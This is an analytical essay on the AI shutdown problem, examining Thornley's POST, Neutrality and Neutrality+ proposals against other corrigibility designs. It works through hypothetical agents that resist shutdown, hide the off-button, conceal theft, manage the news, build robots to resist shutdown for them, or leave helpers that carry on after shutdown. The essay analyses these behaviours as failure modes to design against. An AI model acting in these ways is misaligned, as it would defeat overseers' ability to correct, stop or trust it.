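Someone may have no preference between a job as an accountant and a job as a clown. They would prefer the clown job with a slightly higher salary to the same job without it, but they would still not prefer it to the accountant's job. Thornley, who uses these careers as an example in an earlier online post, calls this a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that remains after some improvement to one of the options.

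Indifference differs from a preferential gap because any improvement to one option ends it. Someone indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will take whichever one gets a fourth. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has at least one preferential gap, and complete otherwise.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first when offered both. If it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference between them.

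### Why complete preferences make an agent care when it stops

We can apply a simple theorem from the earlier post to the two-day example. A useful agent should prefer a two-day total of 9 to a two-day total of 4. We can compare both outcomes with a third, in which the agent gets 4 on day one and then shuts down.

If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between the one-day 4 and at most one of the two-day outcomes. If it is indifferent between the one-day 4 and the two-day 4, it prefers the two-day 9 to the one-day 4, because the two-day 9 is an improvement on the two-day 4. It then has a reason to delay shutdown. If it is instead indifferent between the one-day 4 and the two-day 9, it prefers the one-day 4 to the two-day 4, so it will sometimes have a reason to bring shutdown forward.

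With preferential gaps, the agent can lack a preference in both comparisons and still prefer 9 to 4 when it runs for two days.

### From POST to Neutrality

A trajectory is one possible course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. In the two-day example, it prefers 4 to 1 when both outcomes are one-day, and 9 to 4 when both are two-day, but it has no preference between any one-day outcome and any two-day outcome.

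Agents usually choose between actions with uncertain results, which decision theorists call lotteries. Two lotteries are same-length if they give non-zero probability to exactly the same lengths. A 60 per cent chance of running for one step and a 40 per cent chance of running for two is same-length with a 90 per cent chance of one and a 10 per cent chance of two, but not with the certainty of running for one step.

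Thornley shows that, given three further conditions, an agent with POST has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One condition is that the agent's preferences are not circular. This rules out some preferences that look reasonable. For example, the agent can't prefer a certain $3 over one step to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 over one step and a one-third chance of $5 over two steps. The obvious reason to prefer the $3 is that it is better whenever the lengths match, but the same reasoning would give the agent circular preferences over a series of six lotteries.

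The next condition concerns paying to change the odds. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. The seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, but the customer has no preference between the flavours. The customer should refuse, because the dollar would only shift probability between outcomes they don't rank. Accepting would be especially odd if they were happy to spin the wheel on days when they could choose a flavour directly.

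Together, these conditions imply Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up anything of value to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, if lotteries *X* and *Y* are same-length, *X* is at least as good as *Y* given each possible length, and *X* is better given at least one, then the agent reliably chooses *X*. The proof is as follows.

1. Divide each lottery into parts, one for each length it might have.
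2. The parts of *X* have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them.
3. Moving from *X* to *Y* changes the odds of the different lengths, makes at least one part worse and makes none better. It is therefore a costly shift between things the agent doesn't rank.
4. By the ice cream condition, the agent prefers *X*.

### Allow or Resist

Thornley applies this to an agent that cares only about making paperclips and expects people to try to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and then has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the second step and making two more. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second and making two.

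Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, while resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late, so the agent allows it.

Thornley argues that nearly all resistance has this form, because it uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

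Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay if doing so makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent doesn't similarly prefer lasting two steps and making two paperclips to lasting one step and making one, so by its own standards it loses nothing if it allows shutdown.

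That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but Thorstad also objects to what people could lose. They may want an agent to run for longer because it could do more good, and there is no limit to how much they might lose if it doesn't care how long it runs. In Thornley's example the average loss is 0.6 paperclips, which people may gladly accept if they never wanted paperclips.

### Why Neutrality leaves Rush and Build open

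In the two-day example, Rush does better than Build if shutdown is early (4 to 1), and Build does better if shutdown is late (9 to 4). Neither plan is at least as good as the other in both cases, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

Thornley points out the same gap in Exploit or Invest, the choice between $1 for a user now and $3 later. Exploit is better by $1 if shutdown comes early, and Invest is better by $2 if it comes late. Thornley considers this gap an advantage of the proposal because it leaves a neutral agent free to invest, but it also leaves the agent free to hurry.

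The earlier post has a similar principle, Timestep Dominance, which compares the expected total utility of two options given shutdown at each step. It leaves the same gap. In one of the post's examples, Spend yields 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while Invest yields nothing at the first step and 10 at every later one. Invest is better unless shutdown comes at the first step, but because of that exception, Timestep Dominance doesn't rank either option above the other.

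Such exceptions are common. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives some probability to every length, because if it ruled one out, no later evidence could change its mind. So there is always some chance that shutdown will come just after the agent has made an investment and before it has gained anything from it. If the agent counts only what it has gained before shutdown, Neutrality can't require the investment.

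The result changes if the agent values what other people can do with its unfinished work. Suppose people can get a value of 3 from a half-finished Build after an early shutdown, and the agent counts that value. Build is then worth 4 if shutdown comes early, the same as Rush, and is still worth more than Rush if shutdown comes late, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose Build at every *p* between 0 and 1.

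But Thornley suggests training agents not to care about what happens after they shut down, so that they have little reason to create helpers that would resist shutdown. Such an agent would ignore the 3, and Neutrality would again allow Rush.

### How the agent might choose

If nothing else in the agent's preferences favours Rush or Build, it chooses between them at random. It might then rush when *p* is only 0.01 or build when *p* is 0.99. The agent will sometimes use up the stock for no good reason, though this isn't hurry in the strict sense.

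The earlier post suggests a rule for such cases, which Thornley was still working on with Sami Petersen. The agent first discards any option that Timestep Dominance rules out, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected total utility. In Spend or Invest, where the risk of shutdown is small, it invests. In the two-day example, Timestep Dominance rules out neither plan, so the agent rushes once *p* is above 0.625, as an ordinary maximiser would.

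The rule can make an agent hurry when it would otherwise have resisted shutdown. Suppose again that *p* is 0.7, and that the agent can give up its 1 on day one to hide the button, which reduces the chance of shutdown to 0.1.

| Plan | Yield if shutdown comes early | Yield if it comes late | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Build | 1 | 9 | 3.4 |
| Hide the button and build | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |

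An ordinary maximiser hides the button. Timestep Dominance rules this out, because hiding the button yields 1 less than Build no matter when shutdown comes. That leaves Rush and Build, and the agent rushes because Rush yields 4 and Build yields 3.4.

The rule also gives the agent circular preferences over the same three plans. If we offer them two at a time, the agent chooses Build over hiding the button, hiding the button over Rush, and Rush over Build. This breaks one of the conditions Thornley uses to extend POST to lotteries. The post mentions a related challenge, Audere's theorem, which shows that two conditions together lead to circular preferences. An agent seemingly must meet both to be useful and willing to shut down. Thornley thinks the challenge can be overcome. The later paper instead uses a different condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent ignores how probable each length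 is.

### Would the agent resist at random?

An agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths chooses between them at random, so it might seem likely to resist shutdown some of the time.

Thornley replies that, outside training, the agent will choose between lotteries in which it could run for any length of time. Allowing shutdown might give it a 99 per cent chance of stopping early, and resisting a one per cent chance. These are same-length lotteries, so the agent can prefer one to the other. If resisting uses up anything the agent values, Neutrality implies that the agent reliably allows shutdown.

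The reply works only if the agent never treats a length as impossible. Thornley argues that a competent agent never would, because an agent that did would accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing otherwise.

### Would the agent fill in its gaps?

A money pump is a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Someone with the better-paid clown job might swap it for the accountant's job, since they have no preference between the two, and then swap that for the worse-paid clown job for the same reason. Some researchers argue that advanced agents will complete their preferences to avoid such losses. If a neutral agent did so, it could go back to resisting shutdown as well as hurrying.

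Thornley and Petersen reply that an agent can avoid these losses and keep its gaps. For example, it could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. The person who left the better-paid clown job would then turn down the worse-paid one.

According to the earlier post, this is only a partial answer. An agent that follows such a policy acts as if it were gradually filling in the gaps in its preferences, and after a wide enough variety of choices it will behave like an agent with complete preferences. The agent may also have no reason to protect its gaps, although it has a reason to protect its existing preferences. Thornley tentatively responds that filling in the gaps would use up resources. Gaining a preference between different lengths wouldn't improve the agent's results given any particular length, so Timestep Dominance would forbid using resources on it.

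Neutral agents face another money pump because they violate Independence, the principle that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which of the two an agent prefers. In Thornley's example, lotteries *X* and *Y* both yield 1 if shutdown comes early. If it comes late, *X* yields 6 and *Y* yields 5, so the agent prefers *X*. Late shutdown has a 20 per cent chance under *X* and an 80 per cent chance under *Y*. Now suppose a coin toss might replace whichever lottery the agent chooses with one that guarantees late shutdown and yields 1. Given late shutdown, *X* is now worth about 1.8 on average and *Y* about 2.8, so the agent prefers *Y*.

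An agent might change its preferences to avoid being exploited in this way. If it came to prefer *Y* to *X* without the coin toss, it would sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. A neutral agent would also make them in whatever way used the fewest resources, which would probably be easy for people to notice.

### Gaps in people's preferences

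Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but they want agents to be able to represent that people can't compare some options. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently next time.

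This could make an agent less likely to hurry in the off-switch game, where it has less reason to wait for people if it thinks they make mistakes. An agent that recognised the gaps as gaps wouldn't count them as mistakes.

Recognising the gaps wouldn't help in the two-day example. People who want as much as possible from the stock have no gap between a one-day 4 and a two-day 9, so an agent that adopts their preferences won't have one either, and will choose between Rush and Build as an ordinary maximiser does.

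## Does an agent that ignores the odds of each shutdown time hurry?

Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent chooses Rush or Build. Thornley therefore proposes a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how probable each shutdown time is. In the two-day example, such an agent doesn't start rushing when it learns that shutdown has become more likely. Its choice depends on how much weight its training gave to early shutdown, so a badly trained agent could rush at every *p*.

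### Adding up the lengths

An ordinary maximiser multiplies a plan's value at each trajectory length by the probability of that length before adding up. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves out the multiplication. It scores a plan *X* as

Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ),

where *X*ₗ is what the plan leads to if the agent runs for exactly *l* steps, and *u*ₗ is the agent's utility function for outcomes of that length. The sum covers every length that has a non-zero probability. If two plans are same-length lotteries, the agent reliably chooses the one with the higher score.

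In the two-day example, Build yields 1 if the agent runs for one day and 9 if it runs for two, so it scores 10. Rush yields 4 in both cases, so it scores 8. The agent therefore builds at every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Thornley doesn't apply the condition to hurrying, but this result follows from the formula.

Hiding the button to reduce the chance of shutdown scores 0 + 8 = 8, two less than Build. Each plan has one score regardless of the alternatives, so the agent avoids the circular preferences that Thornley's earlier rule produced. It also no longer chooses between Rush and Build at random. Thornley notes that Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries, the only kind Thornley expects a competent agent to face in use.

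Thornley compares a Neutrality+ agent to an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the odds of shutdown at any step. The comparison explains why the agent doesn't resist shutdown, but not why it doesn't hurry. The ordinary maximiser in the two-day example can't affect *p* either, yet it rushes once *p* is above 0.625. The Neutrality+ agent differs because the weights it acts on come from its training, not from its evidence about *p*. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as taking the distribution over lengths "as fixed (though not necessarily uniform)".

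### How training sets the weight on early shutdown

Adding up utilities for different lengths makes sense only if they are in the same units. If we multiplied every one-day utility by ten, the agent would still make the same choices among one-day outcomes, but Rush would now score 44 and Build 19. Thornley fixes the units with a condition called the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It uses pairs of lotteries like these, in which an agent earns money for a user:

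- **Early:** a half chance of running for one step and earning $1, and a half chance of running for two steps and earning nothing.
- **Late:** a half chance of running for one step and earning nothing, and a half chance of running for two steps and earning $1.

Both lotteries have the same odds of each length and differ only in whether the dollar comes with the short run or the long one. If the agent is indifferent between the lotteries, it values a dollar equally in either run.

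To produce this indifference, developers first train the agent to choose between Early and Late at random. An agent that chooses at random could still have a preferential gap, so they also train it to choose Early reliably when Early pays two dollars instead of one, and to respond in the same way to other improvements and worsenings. Thornley proves that if an agent's preferences meet two further conditions, one such pair of options fixes the exchange rate between two lengths for every other pair.

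The exchange rate needn't be one to one. If an extra $1 in a short run counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long run, the agent acts as if the short run were half as likely as the long one. More generally, if an extra 1 in the one-day case counts as much as an extra *x* in the two-day case, the weight on early shutdown is

*w* = *x*/(1 + *x*).

When the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, Build scores 9 − 8*w* and Rush scores 4. The agent rushes when *w* is above 0.625, which means *x* is above 5/3.

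| Value of *x* | Weight on early shutdown, *w* | Score for Build | Agent's choice at any *p* between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.92 | builds |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 6.33 | builds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | builds |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | rushes |

In the example Exploit or Invest, the agent chooses between $1 for a user now and $3 later. Thornley says that Neutrality+ ensures the agent will choose Invest. With equal weights it does, because Invest scores 3 and Exploit scores 2. But if *w*, the weight on early shutdown, were above two thirds, the agent would choose Exploit, even though the real chance of early shutdown in the example is only one per cent.

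As Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developers can also use a standard discount factor γ to train the agent to prefer finishing tasks sooner. Build then scores 1 + 8γ(1 − *w*). With equal weights, any γ below 0.75 makes the agent rush at every *p*.

### Why the condition follows from Neutrality

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality, the Ramsey Yardstick and two other conditions. The first is that preference and indifference are both transitive, so an agent that prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z* also prefers *X* to *Z*. The second is that if two lotteries have the same odds of each length, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is still indifferent after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

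With equal weights, the proof that the agent prefers Build to Rush takes four steps.

1. Let *A* be a lottery with even odds of each length that yields 1 if shutdown is early and 8 if it is late. Build yields 1 and 9, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Build to *A*.
2. Let *B* have the same odds as *A* but yield 4 if shutdown is early and 5 if it is late. *B* gains 3 in one case and loses 3 in the other. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between *A* and *B*.
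3. Rush yields 4 in both cases, so by Neutrality the agent prefers *B* to Rush.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Build to Rush.

The general proof moves utility between lengths in small steps, until the adjusted lottery is at least as good as the alternative at every length and better at one. With more than two lengths, the proof requires the mixing condition because each step changes the utility at only two of them.

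Under Neutrality, the agent compares plans length by length, so the argument works whatever the odds of each length under Build and Rush, as long as none is zero.

### What news about shutdown can still change

The formula doesn't use the probability of each length, but news about shutdown may still change what the agent expects to achieve at each length. Suppose the agent gets a message that operators will retire it tonight. If the agent is still running tomorrow, something unusual has happened, and it may have lost access to the tools it needs.

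Let *c* be the chance that the agent can finish the work if it is still running on day two. With equal weights, Build scores 1 + (1 + 8*c*), or 2 + 8*c*, and Rush still scores 8, so the agent rushes if the message lowers *c* below 0.75. A smaller weight on early shutdown makes rushing less likely. If *w* is 0.01, the agent rushes only if *c* is below about 0.38.

The same formula applies to failures that don't count as shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so that agents will still take care to avoid accidents. In one example, a litter-collecting robot is certain to receive the signal at step five. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of collecting 4 or being hit by a car and collecting nothing. If it waits for the road to clear, it collects 3 for certain. Both plans have the same trajectory length, so the robot compares an expected 2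 with a certain 3 and waits.

An agent that responds to the risk of being hit by a car will also respond to the risk of a power cut. If there is a probability *q* that someone will cut the power without sending the signal, then *c* is 1 − *q* and the Neutrality+ agent rushes when *q* is above 0.25. If a power cut is the only risk, an ordinary maximiser rushes when *q* is above 0.625. The Neutrality+ agent has a lower threshold because it already puts half its weight on early shutdown. Operators who retire an agent by unplugging it, instead of sending the signal, could therefore make it hurry.

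### When early shutdown is certain

If *p* is exactly 1, the two-day length has zero probability and drops out of the sum. Rush then scores 4 and Build scores 1, so the agent rushes. At *p* = 0.999999, an agent with equal weights still builds, provided it could finish the work if it survived.

The litter-collecting robot is certain of when it will be shut down, which is a simplification to keep the example short. Thornley argues that a competent agent never rules out any length of time before shutdown, which implies that it would never have that certainty.

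The argument shows why certainty about shutdown would be a mistake, but a trained agent might still make that mistake. A system that stores probabilities with limited precision could round a tiny chance of survival down to zero. A sudden change in behaviour between near certainty and certainty might also be hard for a neural network to learn, so a network that learned to rush when shutdown was certain might rush too when it was only very likely.

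### How haste changes over a long run

A longer run has many possible lengths, and the agent correctly rules out each one it survives past. Each remaining length then has a larger share of the total weight. If *k* equally weighted lengths are left, shutdown immediately after the current step has a weight of 1/*k*.

Suppose the agent can have 4 now, or 5 at the next step if it is still running. With *k* lengths left, waiting scores 5(1 − 1/*k*), so the agent waits if more than five lengths are left and takes the 4 if fewer than five are. In general, waiting one step scores higher only if it multiplies the gain by more than *k*/(*k* − 1).

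| Lengths left, *k* | Weight on shutdown after this step | Extra gain needed to wait one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 1% |
| 10 | 10% | about 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

So the agent becomes hastier towards the end even if the real risk of shutdown is constant. Its behaviour may look much like that of an ordinary maximiser shortly before shutdown, although the agent isn't responding to news about *p*.

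Developers can avoid this by using geometric weights, where each length's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the previous length's weight. If there is no longest possible length, the next step always has a weight of 1 − γ, as in ordinary discounting. If there is a fixed maximum, the weight on the next step rises as fewer lengths remain. With γ at 0.99, it is about 1.6 per cent when 100 lengths are left and 10.5 per cent when ten are left.

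An agent that rules out no length must sum over infinitely many lengths. With equal weights, the scores for both Rush and Build would be infinite. Thornley proves Neutrality+ for a finite number of lengths and says that developers can extend it to infinitely many by choosing the scales carefully. Geometric weights would work as long as later utilities don't grow too fast.

With equal weights, the agent's choice also depends on how finely the designers divide time. Suppose there are three possible shutdown times after the day-one yield but before the day-two yield, and one afterwards. Rush scores 4 × 4 = 16 and Build scores 3 × 1 + 9 = 12, so the agent rushes. Designers therefore can't treat equal weights as a safe default.

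Where the count starts also matters. Thornley's trajectories run from the agent's start, so its weights stay attached to the same dates as time passes. If training instead attached them to the number of steps remaining, the agent might abandon its own plans. Suppose it always put half its weight on shutdown after the current step and none on shutdown after the following one. On Monday, it would plan to pass up 4 on Tuesday for 5 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it would value the 5 at only 2.5 and take the 4. Geometric weights over an open horizon avoid this problem too.

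### Is a fixed weight better than none?

Thornley claims that Neutrality+ has an advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents over-invest and have no reason to stay able to shut down. A Neutrality+ agent gives early shutdown some weight, which should help with both problems.

Even a small weight can make the agent prepare for shutdown. In the careful-building example, where giving up 0.1 avoids an accident that causes a loss of 1,000, a Neutrality+ agent takes the precaution if *w* is above about 0.0001. This holds only if the agent's utility for short runs includes the accident, which might not be the case if developers train the agent to ignore whatever happens after it shuts down.

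The agent's willingness to prepare also stays the same as shutdown approaches. Suppose an agent coordinating drones can land them early, which loses 2 units of value but prevents a loss of 100 if shutdown comes that night. With *w* at 0.01, the agent values this protection at only 1, so it leaves the drones in the air even when *p* is 0.9.

Neutrality+ agents have a smaller advantage over designs that over-invest if developers set a low weight on early shutdown, which Thornley assumes in arguing that these agents can be useful. When *p* is 0.9, an agent with *w* at 0.01 builds, just as a compensated agent does, and loses just as much by building. The two agents differ only over investments with returns too small to justify a one per cent risk.

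A higher weight would reduce over-investment before a likely shutdown but make the agent too hasty the rest of the time. The table shows each choice's average loss compared with the better plan for the real *p*.

| Real probability of shutdown, *p* | Loss if *w* is below 0.625 (agent builds) | Loss if *w* is above 0.625 (agent rushes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
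| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.92 | 0 |

Thorstad uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a design gives up to be safer. The losses in the table add to the tax from passing up chances to run longer, because they arise even when the agent cannot influence how long it runs.

Developers could avoid these losses by letting *w* follow the agent's own estimate of *p*, but the agent would then hurry like an ordinary maximiser. Operators could instead say when they want quick results. If the agent also values following instructions, a request to finish today raises the score for Rush at both lengths. With equal weights, Build scores 10 and Rush scores 8, so the agent would switch to Rush if following the request were worth more than 1 at each length.

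## What drastic acts can remain when the agent does not hurry?

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown also ignores how its own behaviour changes those odds. So even if it never hurries, it may do something that is almost certain to make people shut it down. It may also arrange for its shutdown to depend on how events turn out, or leave behind helpers that carry on after it stops. Utility indifference discourages none of these. A causal-counterfactual design can discourage the last two but not the first. Neutrality+ also fails to discourage the first, and discourages the others only under certain conditions.

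### Work or Steal

Thornley describes an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. At the first step, it can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and stealing will probably get it shut down. If it is still running at the second step, it adds another $100 whether or not it stole.

| Plan | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if it comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
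| Work | 1 | 101 | 1% | 100 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 99% | 3 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses to work, because stealing would probably cost it the $100. A neutral agent compares the plans separately for each length. Stealing is better by $1 in both cases, so the agent steals, and it would still steal if the second step were worth $1 million. This is the mistake in Thorstad's tax example.

The neutral agent would steal no matter how likely shutdown was, so it isn't hurrying. Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a disadvantage of Neutrality. The paper applies the example only to neutral agents, but the formulas for several other designs give the same result.

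| Design | Score for Work | Score for Steal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 100 | 3 | works |
| Utility indifference (correction term) | 101 | 102 | steals |
| Causal-counterfactual, equal weights, earlier earnings count after shutdown | 51 | 52 | steals |
| Q-learning with overrides | 101 | 102 | steals |
| Neutrality+, equal weights | 102 | 104 | steals |

The compensated agent considers only the case where nobody presses the button, so it compares 102 with 101. The causal-counterfactual agent treats the button as set from outside, so in its calculation theft can't cause a press. If its shutdown utility ignores earlier earnings, it also compares 102 with 101. An agent in the off-switch game would behave better, because it uses the real odds and would also take the high chance of shutdown as a sign that its user objects to theft.

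It is hard to restore the deterrent without giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent gets a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down and uses the real odds of shutdown. Work then scores 0.99 × 101 + 0.01*c*, and Steal scores 0.01 × 102 + 0.99*c*, so the agent works only if *c* is below about 100.99. But an agent that works gets 101 if it keeps running, so any shutdown payoff low enough to deter theft also gives it a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

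Even for an ordinary maximiser, the deterrent depends on people keeping control of the button. If the agent can steal $2 and spend $1 of it to disable the button, it ends up with $101 for certain, more than the $100 it expects from working.

The deterrent also fails when shutdown is nearly certain whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent has a chance *s* of reaching the second step if it works and a one per cent chance if it steals. Work is worth 1 + 100*s* and Steal is worth 3, so an ordinary maximiser steals when *s* is below two per cent. This is hurrying, since the agent would have worked if it had expected to keep running. Once operators have scheduled its retirement, threatening to shut it down does little to restrain it.

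### Can people retrain the agent afterwards?

One of Thornley's three replies is that any agent that isn't fully aligned, meaning it doesn't always do what people want, will sometimes make choices they dislike. This is true, but it doesn't show that giving up the deterrent is worthwhile, since the ordinary maximiser in this example works.

Another reply is that the harm is limited because the agent still lets people shut it down. The third reply is that they can then retrain it. Suppose developers train the agent to care about avoiding illegal acts, and this lowers the value of stealing at the first step from 2 to 0. Working is then better than stealing by 1 at both lengths, so the agent works. On this view, developers have to get POST right on the first attempt, but they can take as many attempts as they need to correct the agent's other preferences.

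Retraining works well in this example because people can return stolen money. Suppose instead that the agent can save $1 by dumping a toxic chemical into a town's water supply. A neutral agent that cares only about money dumps it. People shut the agent down and retrain it so that it doesn't do this again, but the water is still poisoned. If a thousand copies were running, many might have done the same before anyone could retrain them.

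For acts that nobody can undo, developers still have to get the agent's preferences right the first time. Being able to shut the agent down limits the harm from such acts only if people notice in time to stop it.

Developers don't need full alignment to prevent the acts they can foresee. In Work or Steal, any aversion to theft worth more than $1 at each length is enough. The threat of shutdown could also deter acts that nobody thought to train against, but only if the agent expects people to notice them and object.

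An agent that prefers to avoid shutdown also has a reason to hide what it does. Suppose it can pay 50 cents to conceal the theft and keep the chance of early shutdown at one per cent. Stealing secretly is then worth 1.5 + 99 = 100.5 to an ordinary maximiser, slightly more than working. A neutral agent would rather steal openly, because concealment costs 50 cents at each length and otherwise changes only the odds of shutdown. People are therefore more likely to discover the neutral agent's theft and retrain the agent, which supports Thornley's third reply in cases where they can repair the harm.

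People could also threaten something other than shutdown. Thornley suggests pledging to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist shutdown, and a similar threat could deter theft. If people are certain to take the stolen $2 back while the agent is still running, stealing yields nothing at the first step, so the agent works instead. But if they might not catch the agent, it has a reason to hide the money, because losing money isn't shutdown and even a neutral agent will give something up to avoid it. It might also act in advance against whoever would take the money back.

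### Managing the news

A compensated agent can have a reason to get its own shutdown button pressed, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, an agent is about to watch a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so a compensated agent values building the arm at 10.

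The arm doesn't change how the coin lands, but the same reasoning can lead the agent to take harmful gambles. In the two-day example, suppose it can stake the whole stock on a scheme that has a one per cent chance of yielding 100 on day two and otherwise yields nothing. The scheme is worth 1 on average, so the agent would normally prefer Build, which it values at 9. But if it will learn overnight whether the scheme has worked, it can rig the button to be pressed if the scheme fails. Given no press, the scheme must have worked and is worth 100, so the agent gambles the stock at every *p* below 1. It usually loses everything on day one, just as a hurrying agent would use up the stock, although the risk of shutdown didn't affect its choice.

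An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it. Soares and colleagues also describe the reverse case. If the agent knows that people would shut it down after news it considers very good, it has a reason to change how those people behave.

A causal-counterfactual agent has no reason to use the arm, just as it had no reason to use the faulty-stock device. An ordinary maximiser that assigns shutdown a utility of 0 has no reason to use the arm either. Soares and colleagues suggested that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the shutdown problem, but they left the details to later work.

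### Building a robot before the coin lands

Neutral agents can also manage the news, because they evaluate each plan separately for each possible trajectory length. In a case Thornley adapts from the coin example, an agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps, and a coin toss then affects the third. If the coin lands heads, the agent keeps running but earns nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of being shut down before the third step, and earns $3 at that step if it is still running.

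Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after tails, reducing the chance of early shutdown from 80 to 20 per cent. (Thornley's text has the robot act after heads, but the probabilities make sense only if it acts after tails.)

If shutdown comes early, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it comes late, the agent may have seen heads and earned $2, or it may have seen tails, survived and earned $5.

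- **Without the robot**, the chance of tails given late shutdown is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, so the average is $2.50.
- **With the robot**, the chance is 0.4/0.9, or four ninths, so the average is about $3.33.

Building the robot is better if shutdown comes late and no worse if it comes early, so a neutral agent builds it if it is free. An ordinary maximiser would build it too, because doing so raises the overall average from $2.30 to $3.20.

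The agent has to build the robot before the toss, because it would not resist shutdown if it waited and saw tails. Suppose resisting would then cost it $1. Over the remaining steps, allowing shutdown yields $1 if shutdown comes early and $4 if it comes late, while resisting yields $0 or $3, so the agent allows shutdown. To manage the news, it has to commit itself, or something it controls, in advance to an action it would refuse to take once the news arrived.

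An agent needs resources to bind itself. If the robot costs $1, the plan yields $1 given early shutdown and $2.33 given late shutdown. A Neutrality+ agent with equal weights compares the total, $3.33, with the $4.50 it gets from leaving things alone, so it doesn't build the robot. It would build one that cost less than about 42 cents. If its weight on early shutdown were only 0.01, it would pay up to about 82 cents, because it would care more about late shutdown, the case in which the robot helps. So a low weight on early shutdown makes an agent patient but also more willing to manage the news.

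Thornley argues that people can make such commitments expensive and that agents will make little effort to hide them. Suppose the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a one per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 per cent chance. A neutral agent builds it openly because that is cheaper, and people almost certainly shut the agent down.

Thornley also expects that an agent that can bind itself using few resources will mostly commit to shutting itself down after anything but the best news. We can check this in the coin example by adding a free device that shuts the agent down early 99 per cent of the time after heads. The average given late shutdown rises to about $4.86 without the robot and $4.96 with it, so a Neutrality+ agent with equal weights would pay only about five cents for the robot.

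Thornley calls this kind of commitment fairly benign. Here the user loses nothing, because the agent earns nothing more after heads. But if heads brought $2 at the third step, the agent would still use the device, and the user would lose that $2 almost half the time. The commitment is also not benign if the agent can't shut itself down directly and has to provoke people into doing it.

A neutral agent may also resist shutdown directly if it treats a long run as evidence of its power. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip if it stops early and three if it stops late. If it resists, it makes none if it stops early and ten if it stops late, because surviving would suggest that it is powerful enough to make more. Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. A Neutrality+ agent with equal weights scores resisting at 10 and allowing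 shutdown at 4, so it resists.

Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore barely try, and would almost certainly fail. In the example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of reaching the second step by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Helpers that outlast the shutdown

An agent can also accept its own shutdown but make sure that its work continues. In the two-day example, suppose it can give up its 1 on day one to create a helper that finishes the building work on day two, whether or not the agent is still running. This plan yields 8 at every *p*. An ordinary maximiser always prefers it to Rush, and prefers it to Build when *p* is above 0.125. At *p* = 0.7, the agent creates the helper instead of hurrying and does not interfere with its own shutdown button. If people pressed the button because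 the goal was wrong, the helper keeps pursuing that goal. Signing a contract with a builder could have the same effect.

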